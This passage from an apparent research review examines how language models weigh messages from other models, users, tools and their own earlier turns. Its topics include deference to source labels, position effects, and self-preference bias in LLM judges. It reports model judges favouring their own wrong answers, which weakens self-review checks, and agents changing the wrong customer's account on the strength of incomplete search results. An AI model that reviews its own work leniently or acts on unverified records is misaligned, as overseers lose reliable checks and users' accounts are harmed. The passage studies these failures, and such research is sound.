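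One question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was a director from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. Without the upstream message, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose Richter. With it, the model noted that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but chose Wang too "for consistency".

In other cases the model interpreted the question in a way that fitted the message. Asked without a message when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, DeepSeek-V3.2 found a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010, and correctly gave the later date. After a message with the answer 2005, it cited only the league win. Asked about the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*, it switched from the actress's husband, Laurence Olivier, to her character's husband, Rhett Butler. That question is somewhat ambiguous, so following the message is less clearly unreasonable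 than in the Wayne Wang case.

The readers couldn't reliably separate responses that noticed a conflict from those that explained it away, so we don't know how common each kind is. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 usually wrote no substantial reasoning in these cases, despite the instruction. The responses do show that the two models that reasoned at length had usually found the relevant evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

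### How far the results apply

Gong and colleagues gave their downstream models ideal evidence, such as the exact paragraphs needed for an answer. In real systems, a search may miss those paragraphs. The downstream model would then have fewer correct answers for a message to override, but it would also have to rely on the message more often. It isn't clear which effect would matter more.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), five models received a wrong hint together with decisive evidence, and none of their 180 responses gave the hinted answer. When the passages they received didn't contain the answer, the hint made four of the five models more likely to give the hinted answer. The main test had only 18 questions per model, but it shows that models don't always follow what they have been told. A wrong message may have more influence when the evidence takes several steps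 to combine or allows more than one reading.

The overall loss in the main experiment also depends heavily on the upstream model being weak. GPT-4o-mini was right on half of the HotpotQA questions, while GPT-5.4 was right on 84.5%. Using GPT-5.4 as the upstream model changed the value of a message with evidence from −5.7 to +2.3 points. There were fewer overrides, but some correct answers were still lost.

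All the tasks had answers that a program could check, and most were short. An open-ended report may have no single answer for a message to replace, although it can still include a false premise from the message. The main experiments also covered only one handoff. In a small trial with three models in a row and 30 questions, the last model attributed its answer to the upstream message in seven of 16 cases, but this is little evidence of how often an error would survive a longer chain.

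### Wrong messages with useful reasoning

A message with a wrong conclusion can still contain information that helps the downstream model. When Gong and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 as the upstream model on MuSiQue, it answered 87 questions incorrectly, yet its messages raised downstream accuracy on those questions by 10.5 points. Accuracy rose by 19.1 points on the 69 questions that the downstream model couldn't solve alone, but fell by 22.8 points on the 18 it could. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

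Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, studied such messages more directly. Five model calls attempted a problem separately, and another call read their messages and wrote a final answer. The researchers saved the messages and repeated the final call with and without each one. A message's trajectory value is how much including it changes the chance of a correct final answer. Unlike τ, it measures what one message adds to a group of others, so a message that is useful in one group could be redundant in another.

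One problem is to find the greatest possible reduction in thickness when a 250 mm steel slab is rolled between rollers 450 mm in diameter. The accepted answers lie between 6.60 and 7.40 mm. All five messages contained wrong answers, but one message with the answer 1.73 mm also included a usable formula, the roller's radius times the square of the tangent of the contact angle. With a radius of 225 mm and an angle of 10 degrees, this gives 7.00 mm.

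With all five messages, the final model was correct in 13 of 40 attempts. With the message containing the formula removed, it was never correct in 20 attempts. With a different message removed instead, one that gave 39.67 mm, it was correct in 19 of 20. Neither message gave the correct answer, but the first helped the final model and the second misled it. This example isn't typical, because the researchers chose it for its clear contrast.

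Yang and colleagues tested whether such effects were repeatable by running 20 new comparisons for each of 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help Gemma, an open Google model. The benefit held up for 34 of the messages. They estimated that chance would be expected to produce at most about 11 to 21 such confirmations, depending on how they scored the control messages. In a separate test, accuracy was 20 points higher with the helpful messages than with neutral text of the same length in the same place, so length wasn't the main cause.

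The evidence is weaker outside this setting. When one of the five benchmarks was excluded, the number of confirmed messages no longer exceeded the strictest chance estimate, and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, showed little sign of the effect. The format also added wrong answers by requiring the model to answer before explaining in the first five calls. When Gemma reasoned first, the share of wrong answers fell from 52.0% to 32.5% on a set of problems it could solve alone.

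Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge a message only by its final answer. Gong and colleagues likewise found that removing every message would lose more correct answers than it saved. Deciding which wrong messages to keep is difficult, and none of the practical methods Yang and colleagues tried on Gemma could reliably identify the useful ones in advance.

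## Whether models trust other models more than people

Gong and colleagues' downstream models gave up correct answers after reading another model's message. They might have been more careful if the same message had come from a person, since many people believe that language models examine machine output less critically than human input. A plausible reason is that developers increasingly train models not to give in to a user's mistaken opinions, but models still tend to treat search results and tool outputs as authoritative, as Kumar and Chopra point out in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026). Text from another model often arrives in one of those forms.

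The belief that models trust other models more than people conflates the source label with the channel. The source label is the words in the prompt that identify who produced a claim, such as "a friend" or "an LLM" (a large language model). The channel is the part of the conversation that carries the claim, such as a user's message, a tool result or an earlier turn. A user can quote a model, and a tool can return something a person wrote, so evidence about how models respond to one doesn't establish how they respond to the other.

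### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested the effect of source labels directly. Four models answered 300 yes/no questions from each of three sets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) and ETHICS (moral judgements). A sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO" followed each question. The sources were friends, experts or other LLMs, in groups of one, three, five or nine. The members of a group always agreed and were right on a random half of the questions, so the sentence gave no information about the correct answer overall.

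The table gives the results in percent. The second and third columns show how often the models gave the wrong answer that all nine sources had given. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which one person and one LLM disagreed. They show how often a model that changed its answer moved towards the person's answer.

| Question set | Wrong with no message | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Changes towards a human expert | Changes towards a friend |
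|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10.3–12.3 | 36.5 | 16.0 | 91.2 | 39.8 |
| StrategyQA | 3.7–11.3 | 39.0 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 37.9 |
| ETHICS | 13.3–38.3 | 63.9 | 38.7 | 81.3 | 27.9 |

A model that ignored the sources would still agree with a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake alone, which would happen about 11% of the time on BoolQ. Nine wrong LLMs raised agreement only about five points above that baseline, while nine wrong experts raised it about 25. The influence of friends differed from that of LLMs by at most two points on any set.

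The models had no way to detect that the answers were random, and nine agreeing experts would normally be strong evidence. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by four, and nine votes multiply them by about 262,000. Nine LLMs should get much less weight if they were trained on similar text and tended to make the same mistakes. So the experiment shows that the label "expert" has more influence than "LLM", but not that the difference is unreasonable.

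The second experiment contains the best evidence for the common belief that models trust other models more than people. Most changes were towards the expert's answer when the person was an expert, but 60 to 72% were towards the LLM's answer when the person was a friend. Such changes were rare, at about 4% of answers on BoolQ (roughly 100 of 2,400) and StrategyQA, and just under 10% on ETHICS. The order of the sources may also have contributed, because the LLM's answer comes last in the example prompt and Bajaj and Tiganj don't mention swapping the two.

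A more sensitive measure, available only for Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, uses the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer. Nine wrong friends multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 10 on average, nine wrong LLMs by about 40, and nine wrong experts by almost 3,000. By this measure too, LLMs may have slightly more influence than friends, but both have far less than experts.

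The study has no machine equivalent of the human experts, such as "a specialised medical LLM", so comparing experts with LLMs doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being human. The comparison between friends and LLMs is closer to a test of human against machine, and the differences in that comparison were small.

### Stated trust, bets and agreement

Models' ratings of a source can also differ from their choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a gift. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Trust in the algorithm fell when the researchers called it an "LLM agent" and rose when they called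 it an expert algorithm.

The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. Each source had the better record in half the trials, so a model that followed the records would have bet on each equally often. When the task was to predict student performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm in about 68% of cases, although the larger ones did so much less often.

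When Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias. A model whose answers express more trust in people may therefore still favor a machine when it has to choose.

This bias had largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new models mostly bet on whichever source had the better record. They still favoured the algorithm slightly, but the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their trust ratings had also changed. The average gap was close to zero, though all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. These later results are a better guide to current systems, but an algorithm that predicts heart disease is not much like a language model that passes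 its draft to another model.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found even smaller differences in agreement between statements attributed to people and those attributed to LLMs. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 model-written statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including one that named no author, one that attributed the statement to "a person" and one that attributed it to an LLM. This produced 192,000 ratings.

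Compared with naming no author, naming an LLM as the author lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. It raised agreement by 0.60 points for OpenAI's o3-mini, but naming "a person" raised it by 0.67. The first three models agreed slightly more with people than with LLMs, and o3-mini agreed with both almost equally. All these differences are under one point, and with 192,000 ratings even very small differences can be statistically significant.

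The description of the person mattered much more. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about six points overall and 24 points on international relations. In one case, the model scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support China's official position. An average for "human authors" can therefore hide much larger differences in scores between particular kinds of author.

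### Users compared with outside sources

In many systems, the practical comparison is between the user's opinion and a source the model consults. Kumar and Chopra tested eight models on trivia questions they could answer correctly on their own. They then added the same wrong answer to the prompt, attributing it either to a source ("According to the verified source, the answer is [X]") or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer.

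The verified source changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, and in most of them it had more influence than the user. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed neither.

The two sentences also differ in certainty, since "verified" implies that somebody checked the answer and "pretty sure" admits some doubt. When Kumar and Chopra varied only the wording of the source note in a separate test, every open model followed a hedged suggestion least often and a verified source most often. Some of the gap between sources and users may therefore reflect how certain the claim sounded. A "verified source" could also be an encyclopedia written by people, so the result isn't specific to machines.

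In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared more sources in four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, found most plausible.

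Experts, textbooks and several agreeing sources changed the models' answers far more often than a user who wrote "I believe the answer is B." But the user had more influence than an unnamed third person, such as a friend the user had asked. So these models seem to give users some extra weight, but less than they give sources with credentials.

When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. They were also more likely to adopt a source's answer when the prompt gave the source a higher past accuracy, which was set at 20, 50 or 90%.

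Models might also agree with users to please them, even if they would answer differently when the user wouldn't see the response. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models that either the user or only an independent grader would see their answer. Both prompts said that only factual accuracy would affect the score. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The models had picked up who would see the answer, since they could answer questions about it and use it in a separate points game. This suggests that most of the influence came from treating the user's opinion as evidence, at least on factual multiple-choice questions.

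The two studies suggest different answers to whether deference to users and deference to sources are the same thing inside a model. Kumar and Chopra found two patterns in the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, one associated with citing a source and the other with a user's claim, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong users by 41.6 points and with wrong sources by 10.8.

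In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights (numbers learned in training) that supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when those sources were right. The researchers then selected 1,000 weights using only examples with outside sources, and about a third were the same as before. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%.

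These results are compatible if the two kinds of deference share some but not all of their mechanisms. Even in Kumar and Chopra's experiment, removing one pattern had some effect on the other behaviour. A developer who makes a model less deferential to users therefore can't assume that its deference to sources will stay the same or fall by the same amount.

### Tool results and ordinary text

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument about tool results came without experiments, but two other studies have measured the effect of this channel.

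In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, models called a tool named "lookup_answer", which returned a wrong option. The tool was among the most influential sources they tried. They then removed it and had the user report that a tool had returned the same answer. This swayed most of the models nearly as much. The idea that the answer came from a lookup seems to have mattered more than whether the tool or the user delivered it.

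The tool was also described as looking up the answer to the current question. That makes its output sound like an answer key, which a model has good reason to defer to. The result might have been different if the tool had been described as another language model giving its opinion.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the artificial task of naming the colour code assigned to an item. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain if it had too little information. Nothing in the conversation showed which code was correct, so the model couldn't recognise a false one.

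In the first two studies, the conversation contained a tool result followed by a message attributed to Claude. Only one of them gave a code for the right item, and the other concerned a different item. When the tool result gave a false code, Claude adopted it in 14 of 24 trials in the first study and 7 of 24 in the second. It adopted the code from the message attributed to it in 0 of 22 trials in the first study and 0 of 24 in the second. Claude seems clearly more likely to adopt a code from a tool result than from its own earlier message.

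However, the opening message had told Claude to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result fulfilled that instruction. In the third study, Bronder announced two records in advance and told Claude to inspect both. One arrived as a tool result and the other as ordinary text in the same user message. Claude adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Because both rates were so close to 100%, the test could not detect an advantage for tools. But it does show that Claude can accept a false claim outside a tool result if the prompt presents it as a record to use.

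The rates are also unstable, since adoption of the tool's code halved between two runs four days apart. Because Claude had no evidence against the code, adopting it may have been a sensible way to complete the task. In an earlier run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. That run also changed the instructions and invited verification, so the checking tool alone may not explain the improvement. Together, the studies show that Claude responds to how a task presents a claim, but not that it generally prefers tool results.

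### Where the message sits

Comparisons between channels often change more than the sender. A developer's standing instructions go in a system message before the user's question, while a user's comment may come after it. If the two have different effects, the reason could be who sent them or where they appear.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* separates these explanations by testing Qwen3.5-27B on 300 multiple-choice questions that the model almost always answered correctly. The study inserted a note with a wrong answer in one of three places: at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message, or after the answer options. The first two places are next to each other, so moving the note between them changes its channel but not its position relative to the question.

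That move made little difference. The error rate was 3.4 points lower when a bare note such as "The answer is B" appeared in the system message rather than at the start of the user's message, and 5.6 points lower when a false argument followed the note.

Moving the note within the user's message had larger effects, and their direction depended on whether the note included an argument. A note that gave only an answer caused 7.8 percentage points more errors when it came after the options than when it came before the question, while a note with a false argument caused 27.3 points fewer. With the argument before the question, the model got 67.2% of the answers wrong, compared with about 1% with no note. A second, independently written set of prompts gave the same pattern. The study didn't test why, but perhaps an early argument influences how the model works through the question, whereas a bare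 answer has most influence when the model reads it last.

The note's label and tone also affected the error rate. Attributing the note to a professor or to the organiser of the session, instead of to "another participant", added about 10 points for a bare note and about 25 for a note with an argument. The effects of the professor and organiser labels differed by less than two points. Changing "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" to "The answer is B" added 16 points for a bare note and 27 for a note with an argument.

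These results come from one model with its extended reasoning mode turned off, and no note came from a source labelled as a machine. They are still a good reason to be careful with any comparison between a user's message and a tool result. A difference of ten or twenty points could come from position, tone or supporting argument unless the researchers controlled all three.

### When a record contradicts the user

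The experiments so far mostly gave models one false claim and nothing to check it against. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied requests in which a tool result could show that the user was wrong. For example, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but a field in the agent's search result shows that it contains one item. The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and counted how often agents went ahead with the request.

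They ran the tasks on 31 models released before the latest Claude and GPT versions, and focused on the 27 that reliably acted when the claim was true. If the user only asked for the deletion, these models acted in 83% of runs when the folder was empty and 67% when it wasn't. If the user also said the folder was empty, they acted in 95% of runs when this was true and 28% when it was false. The user's statement made the models much better at distinguishing the two cases, apparently because it gave them something specific to check.

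A second set of tasks gave a different result. Here the user asks the agent to cancel a reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search shows one reservation but reports two matches. The 18 agents that reliably acted when only one record matched went ahead with the cancellation in 65% of runs. Adding the claim "There is only one", which the search result contradicted, raised this to 78%. Across all 31 agents, the rise was about seven points, which could be due to chance.

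Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but tend to accept a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. That fits the averages, but the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject matter. In addition, the folder's count proves the user wrong, whereas the user with two matching reservations might still have meant the one on the screen.

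The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never deleted or changed a record that the user had falsely described as empty. When there was a sign of a second matching record, they always opened it and then held back from acting. But when the search returned only the first of two matches, with no sign of the other, they went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs. The tool's description also didn't indicate that results might be incomplete, so the models had no contradiction to notice.

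This can do harm in more realistic settings. The researchers modified a simulated online shop from an existing benchmark, adding a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person asking for help. When the shop's search tool returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The agents could have asked for another detail, such as a street address, but they took the search result as complete.

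In the folder example, trusting the tool over the user is right because a database record is better evidence of a folder's contents than a user's memory. The shop example shows the limits of that trust. Neither example is evidence that models prefer other models' opinions, because the tools returned stored records rather than a model's judgement.

### A narrower version of the claim

Little evidence supports the claim that models trust other models more than people simply because they are models. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, human experts had much more influence than LLMs, and friends had about the same influence as LLMs except when a friend and an LLM disagreed directly. Germani and Spitale found only tiny differences, which varied between models. Bo and colleagues found the strongest preference for machines, in bets, but it had mostly disappeared in newer models.

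There is better support for the narrower claim that models often give more weight to statements presented as verified, official or retrieved than to a user's unsupported opinion. This applies whether the source is a human or a machine, but it matters particularly when models pass text to one another. If one model stores a guess and another retrieves it through a tool called "lookup", the second model can give the guess more weight than it would if the guess were labelled "another LLM thinks". It may be responding to the presentation rather than favoring machine sources.

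The label experiments also measure responses to source labels. No experts, friends or LLMs answered Bajaj and Tiganj's questions, and the sources differed only by a noun in the prompt. Real people and models differ in style, the reasons they give and the mistakes they make. A better test would collect real answers from both and swap the labels, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of its supposed author.

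A model that treats people and machines equally may still trust them too much or too little. GPT-4o-mini gave up about a quarter of its correct answers under every label that Gong and colleagues tried. Differences between models can also be much larger than differences between sources. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus was harder to mislead, but it also accepted fewer corrections.

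## Leniency towards own and model-written text

In many chains, separate calls to the same model draft an answer, review it and decide whether to send it, with only the instructions changed. The reviewer then has the same gaps in its knowledge as the writer, so it may miss an error because it would have made the same one. It may also be lenient, meaning it approves work from one source more readily than equally good work from another.

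Leniency makes an approval weaker evidence that a claim is right. In the earlier diagnosis example, a second model's approval raised the chance that the diagnosis was right from 65% to about 85%. If the reviewer approved 60% of wrong diagnoses instead of 30%, because the same model had written them, the chance would rise only to about 74%.

Researchers have measured four kinds of leniency, which are easy to confuse. A model may favour its own text even when nothing in the prompt names the author. It may favour any text that the prompt labels as its own, whoever wrote it. It may overlook an error in its own earlier turn that it would correct in a user's message. And it may favour model-written text in general.

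### Early measurements of self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote which. The model had to pick the better summary and, in a separate question, the one it had written. All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy.

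Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition caused the preference. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition, though the researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition is the cause. When they labelled summaries with the wrong author, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs on one of two sets of articles. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

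Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how people and models judged pairs of answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The bias score is the difference between these rates, 0.520, and a judge that agreed equally often in both cases would score zero.

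They proposed that familiarity explains the bias. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model was likely to choose those words. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written the answers itself. But they couldn't get perplexity figures for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they didn't test the explanation on it.

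Later evidence suggests familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference as a ratio, where a value above 1 means a judge favours its own output. Among the outputs each judge found most familiar, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions.

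### Bias or a weak judge?

GPT-4's score of 0.520 may overstate its bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in 278. If GPT-4's answers were usually better, many of those 278 were probably close calls, where any judge would agree with people less often.

A model can also favour its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified because their answers were correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

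But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and could vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this weakness from bias. They first measured the probability that a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again:

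self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so only 23.3 points count as self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers 48.1%, which was 1.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it showed no self-preference.

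Across 16 models and nine datasets, the researchers attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. After they accounted for it, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker ones.

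The 90% figure is an average, and over a third of the effect remained for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. Several larger Qwen models also kept a clear preference for their own answers. The study used older models, so newer ones may behave differently.

The uncorrected figure still matters to anyone running a chain, because a wrong answer gets through whether the reviewer is biased or just weak. The two problems need different remedies, though. Replacing Llama 3.3 70B with an equally capable reviewer from another company might remove the 23 points of self-preference, but probably not the other 42.

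*Verification Mirage*, a 2026 study, had six models check answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models favored their own answers more when those answers were wrong than when they were right.

Judges also differ in the direction of their bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's, according to a literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). More capable models were not reliably less biased.

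The test closest to a draft-and-review pipeline found no clear bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) offered four models corrections to their own drafts, after a program had confirmed that the corrections worked. The models accepted them about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft did. The gap of 5.1 percentage points could be due to chance, but the test couldn't rule out a bias of up to about 13 points.

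### Ten judges and a task without prose

Ordinary texts by different authors also differ in style and quality, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) avoided differences in style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each picked the 20 sentences they found most useful from 200 ready-made ones, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total.

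The wording was the same for every model, but their choices still differed. A simple classifier identified which model made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ten models then rated every selection three times without knowing which model had made it, scoring originality, coherence and two other qualities from 1 to 7.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. Two others rated their own significantly lower. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in its own favour, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. To separate bias from such differences in quality, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that estimates several sources of variation at once:

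score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + selection

Here "self" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how good each model's selections are, and the last term for repeated ratings of the same selection. β_S is the advantage judges give their own selections after accounting for these factors.

With all ten judges, β_S was 0.18 points. But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without those two, β_S fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The researchers also found no significant average self-preference when they kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect vary between them.

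That second analysis also found large differences between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own work while others mark it down, even though the average is near zero. The experiment removed wording that might let a model recognise its own text, so it can't rule out self-preference in ordinary prose.

### The effect of the word "own"

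For each judge, Chae and colleagues then paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated almost equally. The judge rated each one again with a label, sometimes "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
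|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their earlier ratings without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label.

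In a follow-up with research proposals, the effect was smaller. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Perhaps the label changes which weaknesses a judge looks for, as well as how leniently it scores.

A shift of 0.4 points matters most when a chain uses a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 4.7, a typical selection in the main experiment would pass if labelled as the judge's own work and fail if labelled as another model's. This could happen in any system that tells a model to review "your draft", even if a different model wrote the draft. Hiding the author should remove the label's effect, although it can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself.

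### Errors in the model's own turn

Text in a model's earlier turn of the conversation is presented as the model's own, even without a label. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether this makes errors harder to correct. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the answer given is 3. The model corrects this answer when it is in the user's message, but when it is at the start of the model's own reply, the model may end its reply without correcting it.

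Tsui inserted the same errors in both places and defined the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct answer | error in own turn) / P(correct answer | error in user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers from errors in its own turn as often as from errors in user messages, and 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own turn. If a model recovered from 80% of errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own turn, its blind spot would be 0.65. Because the measure compares the same errors in both places, it largely excludes cases where the model doesn't know enough to find the mistake.

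The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to flawed solutions to mathematics problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error when prompted to look again. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

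Authorship may not be what causes the difference. When an error is in a user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the error is in its own turn, the model has to continue a text that may already look finished. Tsui therefore describes the effect as one of conversational role, not authorship.

The blind spot also appears to matter much less for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, so moving a draft out of the model's own turn would probably help it catch only a modest share of its real errors.

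In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked models to check code instead of waiting for them to correct it unprompted. Models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one.

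The model's ratings distinguished working from faulty patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. This means the model rated a faulty patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same reply. The AUROC fell mainly because the model rated faulty patches higher.

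When a different model wrote the patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. A developer who tested a reviewer only on other models' code could therefore overestimate how well it would check its own code.

These results matter most for an agent that checks its own work within one long conversation. A handoff usually puts the draft into the next call's input, where the model treats it more like a user's text. Reviewing the draft in a fresh session is a way to do this on purpose. A fork copies the whole conversation, so it would leave the draft in the model's own turn.

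### A shared preference for model-written text

Using a different model as the reviewer may not help if models prefer one another's writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models describe 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose between a model-written and a human-written description of each item. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95% of comparisons, while human judges did so in 36%.

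Both descriptions were of the same product, and in the prompt published with the study's 2024 preprint, *AI AI Bias*, the models had to choose which product to recommend, not which text was better written. So the writing apparently affected how the models judged the product. The evidence is weaker for scientific papers, because people in the preprint also chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than the human-written ones, so the models may have been responding to better writing. The human judges were also a small group of research assistants, not shoppers or reviewers.

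Żatuchin reanalysed the published results to find out whether each model had a special preference for its own text. In his equation, y is how often a model chose a given writer's descriptions over the human ones:

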